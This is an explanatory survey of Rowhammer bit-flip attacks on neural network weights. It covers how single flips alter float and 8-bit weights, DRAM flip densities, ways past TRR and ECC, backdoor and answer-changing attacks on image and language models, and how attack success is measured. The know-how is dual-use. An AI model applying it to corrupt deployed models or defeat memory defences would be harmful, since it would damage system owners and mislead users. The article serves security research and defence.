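# How many flipped bits it takes to subvert a neural network, and how many an attacker can flip

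## Stored weights, flipped bits and Rowhammer

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The machine that runs the trained network loads the weights into memory and normally only reads them. A bit-flip attack changes the network's behaviour by turning a few stored 0s into 1s, or 1s into 0s, in the weights or in the program code that uses them. The attacker doesn't need to take part in training or have permission to write to the model.

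Most of these attacks depend on Rowhammer, a fault in DRAM, the main memory of computers. It lets a program corrupt data it has no permission to change by accessing neighbouring data a great many times. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that the fault was common in memory then on sale, with errors induced in 110 of 129 modules. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) then studied its effect on neural networks and found that one well-placed bit flip could ruin an image classifier. The seriousness of the threat depends on how many flips an attack needs and how many an attacker can cause in real memory. The number needed depends partly on how the computer stores each weight.

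### What one flip does to one weight

A common format is the 32-bit floating-point number, or float, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. It works like scientific notation in base two, so the weight 0.05 is represented as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. The mantissa bits encode the 1.6. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −0.05. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by 2⁻²⁸, about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which makes no practical difference. But flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, raising it from −5 to 123, and the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

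Many deployed models are quantized, meaning they store their weights in fewer bits, commonly eight or four. An 8-bit weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale s shared by a group of weights. If s is 0.001, the weight 0.05 is stored as 50. The usual encoding is two's complement, the format in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), an early attack on quantized networks. In this encoding, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit therefore changes the weight by 128s, compared with s for the lowest bit. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored 85 that becomes −43 when its top bit flips.

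| Format of the weight 0.05 | Bit flipped | Direction | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | sign | 0→1 | −0.05 |
| 32-bit float | top exponent bit | 0→1 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 32-bit float | second exponent bit | 1→0 | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 32-bit float | lowest exponent bit | 0→1 | 0.1 |
| 32-bit float | lowest mantissa bit | 1→0 | 0.049999997 |
| 8-bit integer, s = 0.001 | top bit | 0→1 | −0.078 |
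| 8-bit integer, s = 0.001 | lowest bit | 0→1 | 0.051 |

Flipping an exponent bit of a float from 0 to 1 can do far more damage than flipping one from 1 to 0. A 1→0 flip can only shrink the weight, and most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, so the change is usually less than 1. A 0→1 flip in the top exponent bit multiplies such a weight by 2¹²⁸. (A weight between 1 and 2 in size instead becomes infinity or "not a number".) When Hong and colleagues flipped bits both ways in five small image classifiers, every flip that lowered a model's accuracy by more than a tenth was from 0 to 1.

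An 8-bit weight has no such weak spot, because even the worst flip changes it by about half the range of its group of weights. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found that a single flip in a quantized weight had no observable effect on accuracy 99% of the time. Even 100 random flips in an 8-bit ResNet-20, a small image classifier, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. An attacker therefore has to choose the bits in a quantized model carefully, and usually has to flip several.

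However, a model described as 8-bit is seldom 8-bit throughout. Software usually keeps a few small groups of parameters, such as the biases that each layer adds to its sums, in 32 bits. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in the image classifier ResNet18. A flip in the 32-bit groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip in the quantized weights was zero. Quantization therefore protects against random flips, because nearly all the bits are in the 8-bit weights, but it protects much less against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

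### How Rowhammer flips a bit

DRAM stores each bit in a cell whose tiny capacitor is charged for one binary value and empty for the other. The cells are arranged in rows, and all the cells in a row share a control wire called the wordline. To read anything in a row, the memory controller raises the voltage on that wire, which connects the row's capacitors to a buffer. This step, called activation, drains the cells, and the buffer immediately writes their values back at full strength.

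Capacitors leak, so the controller also refreshes every row at set intervals, at least once every 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 memory that Kim and colleagues tested. A refresh is an activation in which the buffer takes in the row and restores it, but no data is read out. Between refreshes, a cell only has to keep its charge close enough to the right level for the buffer to recognise it.

Rowhammer reduces that margin. Each time a wordline switches on and off, it slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. One activation has no visible effect, but a program can open and close a row about every 50 nanoseconds, so more than a million activations fit between two refreshes, and the disturbance adds up. If a weak cell in a neighbouring row drifts past its limit before its next refresh, the buffer reads the wrong value and the refresh writes it back at full strength. Kim and colleagues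 confirmed that the switching causes the flips, since no bits flipped when they read repeatedly from a row that stayed open.

The Rowhammer threshold is the number of activations at which the first bit flips. The lowest that Kim and colleagues measured was 139,000. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, cite about 10,000 for DDR4, the next generation, and as few as 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power kind. Thresholds fall as cells shrink, because smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together. According to Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*, the threshold also varies within a chip, from row to row and over time, and depends on how the accesses arrive and on the data in the rows involved.

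### Why flippable bits are few, and why an attacker maps them first

A flippable bit is a cell that hammering can flip on a given chip. In the worst module of 2014, about one cell in 1,700 was flippable, while 19 modules had no flippable cells that the tests could find. Luo and colleagues trace the difference between cells to charge traps, flaws in the silicon that catch electrons while a nearby wordline is on and release them when it turns off. A few cells have an efficient trap in a bad place and fail much earlier than most cells, which have none. Manufacturing scatters these flaws differently in every chip, so two chips of the same model have different flippable bits. Looking for cells that leak quickly without hammering is not a useful way to find them. Kim and colleagues picked out about a million of the leakiest cells in each of three modules, and hammering flipped only 700, 220 and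 19 of them.

The direction in which a bit flips also depends on the cell, and can depend on which neighbouring row is hammered. Some cells store a 1 as charge and others store a 0 as charge. Kim and colleagues found that hammered cells nearly always lost charge, so a given cell flipped from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, but not both. However, *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports experiments on DDR4 chips in which hammering the row on one side of a cell pushed electrons in, while hammering the row on the other side drew them out. If a bit flipped from 0 to 1 when the upper row was hammered, it flipped from 1 to 0 when the lower row was hammered.

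Attackers can exploit these flips because they tend to recur in the same cells. In Kim and colleagues' tests, between 73% and 78% of the cells that flipped in any of ten rounds flipped in all ten. An attacker can therefore hammer their own memory beforehand and record which bits flip, a step known as templating. The list in *DeepHammer* gives each flippable bit's page, position within that page, flip direction and probability of flipping.

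An operating system allocates main memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB, or 32,768 bits. One page holds 1,024 float weights or 4,096 8-bit weights. The system may put a page of weights almost anywhere in physical memory, but it does not rearrange the bits within the page. A weight bit at position 9,000 of its page will therefore always be at position 9,000 of some physical page, and to flip it the attacker needs a physical page where the bit at that position can be flipped in the right direction.

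Some rough arithmetic shows how strict this is. Suppose one cell in 2,000 is flippable, with half flipping in each direction and all scattered at random. A given position is usable in one physical page out of 4,000, which leaves about a thousand suitable pages in 16 GiB of memory. Two given positions are both usable in only one page out of 16 million, and 16 GiB holds only 4.2 million pages. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) therefore plans for about one chosen flip per page.

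*GPUHammer* (2025), an attack on a graphics card's memory, produced some flips that could hit the top exponent bit of 16-bit float weights, and one such flip was enough to wreck a model. None of its flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit float, and the attack did limited damage to 32-bit models.

### Two common defences

Refreshing all memory more often would stop Rowhammer, but Kim and colleagues calculated that the interval their worst modules required, about 8 milliseconds, would make the memory spend 11% to 35% of its time refreshing. Manufacturers chose a method with less overhead, targeted row refresh (TRR), which DRAM chips have carried since DDR4. TRR detects rows with unusually many activations and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before the damage builds up. But the tracking circuit has limited room and may follow only around 16 rows in each bank (one of the separate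 arrays that make up a chip), or only sample recent accesses. An attacker can therefore make it miss the rows causing the damage by repeatedly activating enough other rows.

Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits with each word, typically eight for every 64, and uses them to check the word on each read. The standard code corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. Most flips are alone in their word, so ECC corrects most of them. In one of the worst modules of 2014, 9.7 million words contained a single flippable cell, about 182,000 contained two, and 2,266 contained three or four.

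Two flips in a word give the attacker a crash rather than a changed weight, because the hardware detects the error but cannot correct it. With three or more, the code guarantees neither detection nor correction. It may miss the error entirely, and *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) notes that the correction logic may even flip another, correct bit. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that templating ECC memory in preparation for an attack also triggers errors that the system can detect.

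ECC raises the number of flips an attacker must produce, but it is not a complete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) took over a machine through an NVIDIA graphics card with ECC switched on. Consumer computers also rarely have ECC, and it is off by default on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory.

### The usual attacker and the usual measures

Nearly all of this research assumes that the attacker runs an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same physical machine as the model. This is plausible on cloud services that rent one machine to several customers. The research usually also assumes that the attacker knows the weights. Yao and colleagues justify this by noting that many services run publicly available pre-trained models, and that private weights can leak through side channels such as power use. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026)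 makes the same assumption for language models, many of which have openly published weights.

It is still a strong assumption, and not every attack requires it. Hong and colleagues also considered a "blind" attacker who cannot control the flips and knows nothing about the model. Abumandour and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's layout but none of its weights.

The measure of an attack's success depends on its goal. Yao and colleagues try to wreck a model, and count an attack as successful when accuracy falls to about the level of random guessing. Two figures measure the success of a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model err only when an input carries a chosen trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted output. Clean accuracy is the attacked model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants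 to keep high to avoid suspicion. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports an ASR close to 90% with clean accuracy above 83%.

Some authors use "attack success rate" differently. Abumandour and colleagues report a rate of 81.5% to 100%, meaning the share of repeated attacks that reduced the model to guessing. "Run success rate" is a clearer name for this measure, since an attack success rate of 90% could mean either that one attack works on nine inputs in ten or that nine out of ten attacks work.

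### Flips needed and flips supplied

These percentages mean little without the flip budget, the largest number of bits the attacker may change. In a simulation, the experimenter picks that number, and software can flip any bit. Such an experiment measures how many flips an attack needs, which depends on the model, its number format and the attacker's goal. On a real machine, the memory chip limits how many bits can flip, which ones, and whether each can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

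Roy and colleagues list two early backdoor attacks, TBT and ProFlip, that need 84 and 12 flips respectively in a ResNet-20. A highly vulnerable 2 GB memory module from 2014 had about ten million flippable cells, more than a hundred thousand times what either attack needs. Yet Roy and colleagues class both attacks as impossible to carry out with Rowhammer, because they were designed without considering which bits can be flipped in a given chip.

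## How many bits can be flipped in main memory, 2014 to 2026

Kim and colleagues found the ten million flippable cells in a 2 GB module of 2014 by hammering it on a laboratory test board that could reopen a row every 55 nanoseconds, and by choosing the data in the surrounding cells. An attacker has to work through an ordinary processor, which reaches memory more slowly, and on newer machines must also get around the memory's defences.

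### The same module on a test board and in a PC

Kim and colleagues also put one vulnerable 2 GB DDR3 module, which gave millions of flips on the test board, into four ordinary computers. It gave 22,871 flips in a machine with an Intel Haswell processor, 20,722 and 16,117 in two older Intel machines, and 59 in an AMD machine.

Flip density, the number of flippable bits per million bits of memory, makes such counts comparable. The Haswell result is 1.3 per million, and the AMD result is 0.003. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), a summary of the 2014 work, reports that the worst modules from the three manufacturers had 590, 150 and 19 per million on the test board.

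Much of the gap probably comes from differences in hammering speed. The Haswell machine made 12.3 million memory accesses a second, split between two rows, so each row opened at most 390,000 times between refreshes. The AMD machine reached about half that, or 195,000, not far above the 139,000 needed for the first flip in the weakest module. The test board could reach nearly 1.2 million. *Revisiting RowHammer* later found that the number of flips grows as a power of the number of activations, so a processor that hammers at half the speed can cause far fewer than half as many flips.

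### Fewer activations for the first flip

The usual thresholds for flipping a bit, 139,000 row activations for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, exaggerate the decline. The DDR3 figure, from 2014, counts activations of a single row. The other two come from *Revisiting RowHammer*, which tested 1,580 chips by hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row and counted the activations of each. The two rows together were therefore activated 20,000 times for DDR4 and 9,600 times for LPDDR4.

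That study also tested DDR3, so the memory types can be compared directly. The table lists the most vulnerable chip in each group. The last column is the total multiplied by the shortest time each memory type allows between activations.

| Memory | Activations of each row | Total for both rows | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, before 2014 | 69,200 | 138,400 | 7.3 ms |
| DDR3, 2014 and later | 22,400 | 44,800 | 2.4 ms |
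| DDR4, older | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1.8 ms |
| DDR4, newer | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 ms |
| LPDDR4, older | 16,800 | 33,600 | 2.0 ms |
| LPDDR4, newer | 4,800 | 9,600 | 0.6 ms |

By this measure, the threshold fell by a factor of about 14. The weakest LPDDR4 chip needed less than a millisecond of hammering to flip a bit, while the memory normally goes at least 32 milliseconds between refreshes of a row.

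The trend had exceptions. One manufacturer's lowest DDR3 threshold rose from 69,200 to 85,000 between the older and newer chips, and another manufacturer's weakest newer DDR4 chip needed 40,000 activations of each row to flip a bit. Every DDR4 and LPDDR4 chip had bit flips within 150,000 activations of each row, but many DDR3 chips did not. All of these tests ran with refresh and TRR switched off, so they measure how weak the cells are. An attacker on a working machine also has to overcome those defences.

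### How targeted row refresh seemed to end the problem

For a few years, TRR appeared to be enough to prevent bit flips. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) tested 42 DDR4 modules. Each module carries a small chip that records how many activations its rows can withstand, and in most of the modules the recorded value was "unlimited". The hammering methods known at the time, which used one or two rows, flipped no bits in any of the 42.

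Frigo and colleagues then wrote a program that searched automatically for access sequences that TRR would miss. They ran it for more than six hours on each of the 42 modules, and it found working sequences for 13 of them, or 31%. It succeeded on 7 of 16 modules from one manufacturer, 4 of 12 from another and 2 of 14 from the third. A simpler version of the program worked on 5 of 13 mobile phones.

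Frigo and colleagues swept 256 MB of each vulnerable module, using the best sequence for that module, and counted between 5 and 190,037 flips, or 0.002 to 88 per million bits. The highest count came from the oldest module, and the next highest was 32,723, or 15 per million. One manufacturer's vulnerable modules gave only 5 to 22 flips each, but occasionally gave many more when the same rows were hammered repeatedly. The researchers took this as a sign that the cells were weak and that their search had not yet found the right sequence. They also warned that the 29 modules without flips were not necessarily immune.

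Two years later, *BLACKSMITH* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that warning. It searched a wider range of access sequences and flipped bits in all 40 of the DDR4 modules it tested. According to the *BLACKSMITH* (2022) poster, that was 2.6 times as many modules as the best earlier method could affect, with 87 times as many flips on average. The earlier method would therefore have worked on about 15 of the 40. Most of the rise from 31% to 100% of modules came from better searching rather than worse memory, and a low count in any of these studies is only a lower limit on how many bits can be flipped in the chip.

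### Flip densities in attacks on neural networks

Three attack papers from 2026 report the flippable bits that their authors found on their own machines.

Roy and colleagues profiled three 8 GB DDR4 modules with *BLACKSMITH*'s search program. They found at least one flippable bit in 18,637 pages of the SK Hynix module, 96,293 pages of the Micron module and 159,719 pages of the Samsung module. They report these as 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of about 262,000 pages, which is 1 GiB at 4 KiB per page, so the percentages seem to describe an eighth of each module. They hammered four rows at a time for 500 refresh cycles because the number of flips in a row varied widely between attempts at 100 or 200 cycles but had settled by 500.

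They do not give the total number of flippable bits, but the page counts imply at least 2.2, 11 and 19 per million, assuming one per vulnerable page. If the bits were scattered at random, some pages would hold several, and the densities would be 2.3, 14 and 29. The real figures are probably higher, because flips seem to cluster. In one test on the Micron module, hammering 112 pages flipped 3,409 bits, an average of about 30 per page. Random scattering would put fewer than two in a typical vulnerable page.

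Abumandour and colleagues tested two 8 GB Samsung DDR4 modules in a server with an Intel Kaby Lake processor. In four 16 MiB stretches of memory, they found 20,088 flippable bits, or 37.4 per million bits, split almost evenly between flips from 0 to 1 and flips from 1 to 0.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) report by far the largest count, 5,490,033 flippable bits. Their attack, *TFL*, changes a language model's answers to chosen questions. About half of the bits flip from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0. Their main test machine held two 4 GB DDR3 modules, and they also tested an 8 GB DDR4 module. They do not say how much memory they profiled or for how long. The density is 80 flippable bits per million if the count covers both DDR3 modules, or 160 if it covers only one.

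| Memory and test | Flippable bits found | Memory searched | Per million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, worst module on a test board (Kim and colleagues) | about 10 million | 2 GB | 590 |
| DDR3 in a Haswell PC (Kim and colleagues) | 22,871 | 2 GB | 1.3 |
| DDR4, lowest count above zero (Frigo and colleagues) | 5 | 256 MB | 0.002 |
| DDR4, highest count (Frigo and colleagues) | 190,037 | 256 MB | 88 |
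| DDR4, SK Hynix (Roy and colleagues) | at least 18,637 | 1 GiB (inferred) | at least 2.2 |
| DDR4, Micron (Roy and colleagues) | at least 96,293 | 1 GiB (inferred) | at least 11 |
| DDR4, Samsung (Roy and colleagues) | at least 159,719 | 1 GiB (inferred) | at least 19 |
| DDR4 server (Abumandour and colleagues) | 20,088 | 64 MiB | 37.4 |
| Mainly DDR3 (Guo and colleagues) | 5,490,033 | 8 GB (assumed) | 80 |

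These densities differ by a factor of more than 200,000, and the chips account for only part of the difference. Hammering speed, the time spent searching for access sequences and the data in memory also affect the number of flips. *Revisiting RowHammer* tried several patterns of 0s and 1s and found that no single pattern exposed every flippable bit. An attacker can choose the data in memory while templating it, but the victim page later holds the model's weights, so a bit that flipped during templating may not flip during the attack.

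Roy and colleagues also cite an older figure of 0.05% of cells, or 500 per million. At that density, 16 GiB of memory has about a thousand pages in which the bit at a given position can flip in the right direction. At 37.4 per million it has about 80, and at the SK Hynix module's 2.3 it has about five. Even a module with hundreds of thousands of flippable bits may therefore have very few pages where a chosen bit of one particular weight can be flipped.

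### DDR5

DDR5 memory resisted attack for longer. Guo and colleagues report that ZenHammer, the first successful attack on it, flipped bits in only 1 of 10 modules. Later analyses, they add, found that DDR5 resisted because it refreshes its cells more often, which leaves an attacker fewer activations, and that the cells themselves were no sturdier than before.

In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how TRR operates in DDR5 chips. It has far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, and they are spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes. Their method detects when it has missed a refresh and realigns itself. According to SecurityWeek, it caused flips in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested.

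All 15 came from SK Hynix, so the result is little evidence about memory from Samsung or Micron. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes a complete attack on a standard desktop with a recent AMD processor, in which the flips gave an ordinary program control of the machine, and says work on other systems continues. WhatPSU's *New Phoenix Rowhammer Attack Bypasses On-Die ECC in SK Hynix DDR5 Modules*, a secondary account, mentions thousands of flips in modules made between late 2021 and late 2024. Calculating the density of flips would require knowing how much memory was hammered.

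DDR5 chips also contain on-die ECC, which works inside the chip and is invisible to the rest of the computer. The Phoenix researchers, quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), say that it does not stop Rowhammer.

LPDDR4 chips have similar circuits, which correct one wrong bit in each 128 and so hide most isolated flips. *Revisiting RowHammer* reports that the flips that get through tend to come two or three to a word, and the correction circuit may have caused some of them. They are also harder to predict. In DDR3 and DDR4, at least 97% of flippable cells flipped more reliably the longer the hammering went on. In LPDDR4 only about half did, because one more flip nearby can change what the circuit does to the whole word. On-die ECC therefore makes templating less dependable, even where many flips remain.

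### Servers with ECC

Servers usually add ECC at the level of the whole module, so an attacker needs several flips in the same 64-bit word. *Revisiting RowHammer* measured how much more hammering this takes. In DDR4, the first word with two flips appeared after at most 2.78 times as many activations as the first flip. In newer DDR3, the factor was at most 1.65. At 2.78 times its threshold of 10,000, the weakest DDR4 chip would need about 28,000 activations of each row, or less than 3 milliseconds of hammering.

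Two flips in the same 64-bit word usually crash the machine, so changing a weight unnoticed takes three or more. When one bit in a million flipped, *Revisiting RowHammer* found up to four flips in a single word, but most affected words in DDR3 and DDR4 had only one.

ECCploit showed in 2019 that an attacker could defeat ECC on real systems. For years, however, the published attacks on server memory with ECC targeted DDR3 machines, which had no TRR. On a DDR4 server the attacker has to defeat ECC and TRR at once, which researchers did in 2025. ECC greatly reduces the number of usable flips because it corrects all the isolated ones, so the densities in the table above do not apply to servers that use it.

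### Ordinary computers

The shares of vulnerable modules in these studies, such as 110 of 129 in 2014, 13 of 42 in 2020 and 40 of 40 in 2022, come from memory that researchers chose and then worked on for hours. They don't show how many computers in everyday use would have bits flipped by an automatic attack.

In *FlippyR.AM* (2026), a field study, volunteers ran automated test software on their own machines. The study collected 1,006 data sets from 822 systems, and 126 of the data sets (12.5%) contained flips. In half of the data sets without flips, the software had failed earlier, while working out how the computer's memory addresses correspond to rows of cells. So 12.5% is a fair estimate of how often a ready-made attack would have worked on these machines, but probably a large underestimate of how many had weak cells. Volunteers for a Rowhammer test are also unlikely to own a typical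 mix of computers.

### Thresholds that change over time

A row's threshold varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) measured the same rows thousands of times in 160 DDR4 chips and four high-bandwidth memory chips. In the most extreme row, the highest of 1,000 measurements was 3.5 times the lowest. For 22.4% of rows, the lowest value appeared only once in 1,000 measurements, and one row's lowest value appeared only after 94,467 measurements.

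This mainly makes defence harder. TRR and similar methods have to refresh a row before it reaches its threshold, so their designers need to know the lowest value that threshold will ever take. Measuring one row's threshold 94,467 times takes about 9.5 seconds, and Olgun and colleagues estimate that doing this for every row in a single bank of 262,144 rows would take about 29 days. Even then, a lower value might appear later. They suggest assuming a threshold more than 10% below the lowest one measured and relying on ECC to catch any flips that still occur, but they cannot guarantee that this would prevent every flip. A margin of 10% slowed one defence by 5.9%, and a margin of 50% slowed it by 45%.

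Variation in a row's threshold is less of a problem for an attacker. If the threshold varies between 10,000 and 35,000, an attacker who can hammer each neighbouring row several hundred thousand times between refreshes will always exceed it. The variation matters more where TRR allows only slightly more activations than the threshold, because a bit that flipped during templating may then not flip during the attack, and a single pass over the memory will miss some bits that could flip later.

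### Time per usable flip

Most of an attack's time goes into preparation. On the 2014 test board, hammering each of the 262,144 rows of a 2 GB module for one refresh interval took at least 4.7 hours for a single data pattern. In the most vulnerable module, that averages less than two milliseconds per flippable bit, though Kim and colleagues note that a test to find every flippable bit could take days or weeks.

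With TRR, an attacker must also search for an access sequence that flips bits. Frigo and colleagues spent more than six hours searching on each module, which works out to over an hour per flip for the module with five flips and about two-thirds of a second per flip for the one with 32,723. An attacker needs to do this search only once and can then reuse the sequence. The flips recurred in the three modules they checked, but sometimes only after several attempts.

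Once the map existed, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues took 24 to 32 seconds with 32 prepared pages, compared with 66 to 96 seconds for an earlier attack. They tested it on two image classifiers. An average of 13.9 flips landed on the intended groups of parameters in ResNet18, about one every two seconds, but only 2.5 did in DenseNet121, or one every 10 to 13 seconds.

Those rates apply to an attack that accepts any bit in certain groups of parameters. An attacker who needs one particular bit has to template more memory. If flippable bits are evenly split by direction and scattered at random, there is on average one suitable page in every 210 MiB at 37.4 flippable bits per million, and one in about 3.3 GiB at 2.3 per million.

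## How attack success is measured as flips are added

The number of flips an attack needs depends on what the experimenter counts as success. A model usually gets worse gradually as flips accumulate, so the same attack on the same model can have very different flip counts in two papers.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the model's accuracy, or the attack success rate (ASR), after k flips. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, express it as a relative loss:

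AR(k) = (accuracy before the attack − accuracy after k flips) / accuracy before the attack

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% gives an AR of 0.75. AR(k) is also averaged over the first N flips, which gives one figure per model but doesn't show when the accuracy was lost. Over ten flips, a model that keeps its full accuracy through the first five and loses all of it at the sixth averages 0.5, as does a model that loses half its accuracy at the first flip and nothing afterwards.

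An extra flip can also undo some of the damage. When Galil and colleagues confined their attack to the first layer of ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier, one flip cut accuracy by 59.5%, two flips by 53.7% and three by 82.4%. They show that two sign flips in the same image filter can partly cancel each other out.

Many papers instead fix a goal, such as an accuracy of 11%, and report the fewest flips needed to reach it. Others cap the number of flips and report the attack success rate at that cap, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who can flip only a limited number of bits in a memory module.

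The fourth measure needs repeated attacks. Each run makes its own random choices, such as which images to use when selecting bits. If T is the number of flips a run needs, then

F(k) = P(T ≤ k)

is the share of runs that have reached the goal by k flips. A run that never gets there counts as T = ∞. F(k) can only rise as k grows, and its value at the cap is the run success rate. The median number of flips is the smallest k at which F(k) reaches one half, so if fewer than half of the runs succeed, there is no median within the cap.

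For his master's thesis, *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (2024), Abumandour flipped random bits in the high-precision parameters of 8-bit models, running 500 trials per model. The median number of flips that reduced a model to guessing was 7 for ResNet-8 and 14 for DenseNet121. No practical number of flips reduced ResNet-50 to guessing.

### Ten runs of two attacks

Suppose two attacks get ten runs each, with a cap of 32 flips per run. Attack A succeeds after 3, 4, 4 and 5 flips and fails in the other six runs. Attack B succeeds after 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 flips and fails once.

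| Flips allowed (k) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(k), attack A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| F(k), attack B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Attack A is the better choice only for an attacker with fewer than ten flips, and an attacker who can manage 14 would do much better with B. The median number of flips is 4 for A and 11 for B, but it covers only successful runs, and A fails more often than it works.

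The median over successful runs also depends on the cap. If the experimenter raised the cap to 64 and five of A's failed runs then succeeded after 40 to 60 flips, the same attack's run success rate would rise from 40% to 90%, and its median would rise from 4 to at least 40.

Published average flip counts often leave out failed attacks. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) repeated each experiment 100 times, but for most attacks they recorded flip counts only for successful runs. One attack on VGG-11, another image classifier, succeeded once in 200 attempts, and they dropped that setting from the results.

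Even two points on the curve are more informative than a median. In Abumandour's thesis, ResNet-50 lost at least a tenth of its accuracy in 19.8% of 1,000 runs with 16 flips, and in 52.8% with 32. For ResNet-8, the figures were 99.8% and 100%. Abumandour and colleagues later plotted the whole curve for ten models.

### A threat model without a budget

*A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough criticism of the usual measure. The standard threat model, which dates from *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model and wants to reduce it to random guessing. It rarely limits the number of flips. Hector and colleagues objected that real fault injection, by Rowhammer or laser, delivers only a limited number of faults, partly because each is hard to produce and partly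 because the victim may detect them.

They also thought the goal was too extreme. To test it, they trained five copies each of ResNet-20 and VGG-11, with 8-bit weights, to sort small pictures into ten classes. The copies of each network differed only in their random starting weights. They attacked every copy five times in simulation, choosing bits with a different random sample of 256 images each time, and noted when accuracy fell past each of four thresholds. The table gives each network's average over its 25 attacks, with the lowest and highest average for a single copy in brackets.

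| Accuracy to reach | Flips, ResNet-20 | Flips, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8 (1.6–3.6) | 3.4 (3.0–4.0) |
| 50% | 5.0 (2.4–6.6) | 7.6 (6.6–9.0) |
| 25% | 8.5 (3.6–12.4) | 15.4 (13.2–19.6) |
| 11% | 19.0 (7.0–27.4) | 73.0 (42.6–113.2) |

In VGG-11, about 58 of the 73 flips were used to lower accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the model was already useless. Most of the variation between attacks also arose in this range. For the most resistant copy of VGG-11, the standard deviation was 52 flips at the 11% goal and less than 4 at the 25% goal.

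Copies still differ when the attacker's goal is milder. At 25%, the most resistant ResNet-20 needed 3.4 times as many flips as the weakest. The flip count from a single trained model can therefore be far from typical, whichever threshold is used.

This had already caused confusion. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) reported two averages for the same VGG-11, 56.6 flips and 16.4. Hector and colleagues reran the original code and got about 56. The model that He and colleagues released for checking their results needed only 10 flips, but its weights were unusual. In each layer, all were close to zero except one with a size of about 3. The largest weight in a layer sets the scale for the others, so flipping the top bit of any weight in that layer changed it by about 3, which is a very large change for a weight near zero.

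Training settings also affected the number of flips needed for some models. Hector and colleagues compared two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The choice made no difference for ResNet-20, but it changed the number of flips by almost 20 for VGG-11 at a goal of 20% accuracy, and by about 45 for a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits at the random-guess goal. Changing the distribution of the starting weights had little effect on ResNet-20 and VGG-11, and changed the result for the digit network by at most 10 flips.

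They recommended fixing the number of flips allowed or, if that isn't possible, reporting results for several attack goals of increasing severity. They also asked researchers to report their training settings, look for odd distributions of weights and gradients, and try attacks confined to one layer as well as the standard attack. They rejected evaluations based on a single model and a single set of attack images.

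Some later work does limit the number of flips. Galil and colleagues concentrate on ten flips or fewer, and Abumandour and colleagues stop at 32 for image classifiers and 64 for language models. Velčický and colleagues kept the earlier threat model, which has no such limit, and their runs against an 8-bit VGG-11 with 100 classes took from 60 to 1,106 flips.

### Why published counts do not compare

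The most obvious difference between measurements is the attack's goal. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10% with ten classes, 25% on four-choice questions and 50% on yes-or-no questions, so how far an attack must lower accuracy depends on the task. Velčický and colleagues needed an average of 106 flips to reduce an 8-bit VGG-11 to random guessing with ten classes, and 428 with a hundred.

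Other papers use an easier goal, a 10% relative loss of accuracy, such as a drop from 90% to 81%. Abumandour's thesis reports that ResNet-50 takes a median of 21 flips to reach that goal, but gives no figure for random guessing. The choice of goal can change which attack looks best. Abumandour and colleagues compared their attack with three others in 24 combinations of model and flip density, and theirs reduced the model to random guessing most often in all 24. When the goal was a 10% relative loss, the method of Yao and colleagues did better than theirs in four combinations, and another attack did better in one.

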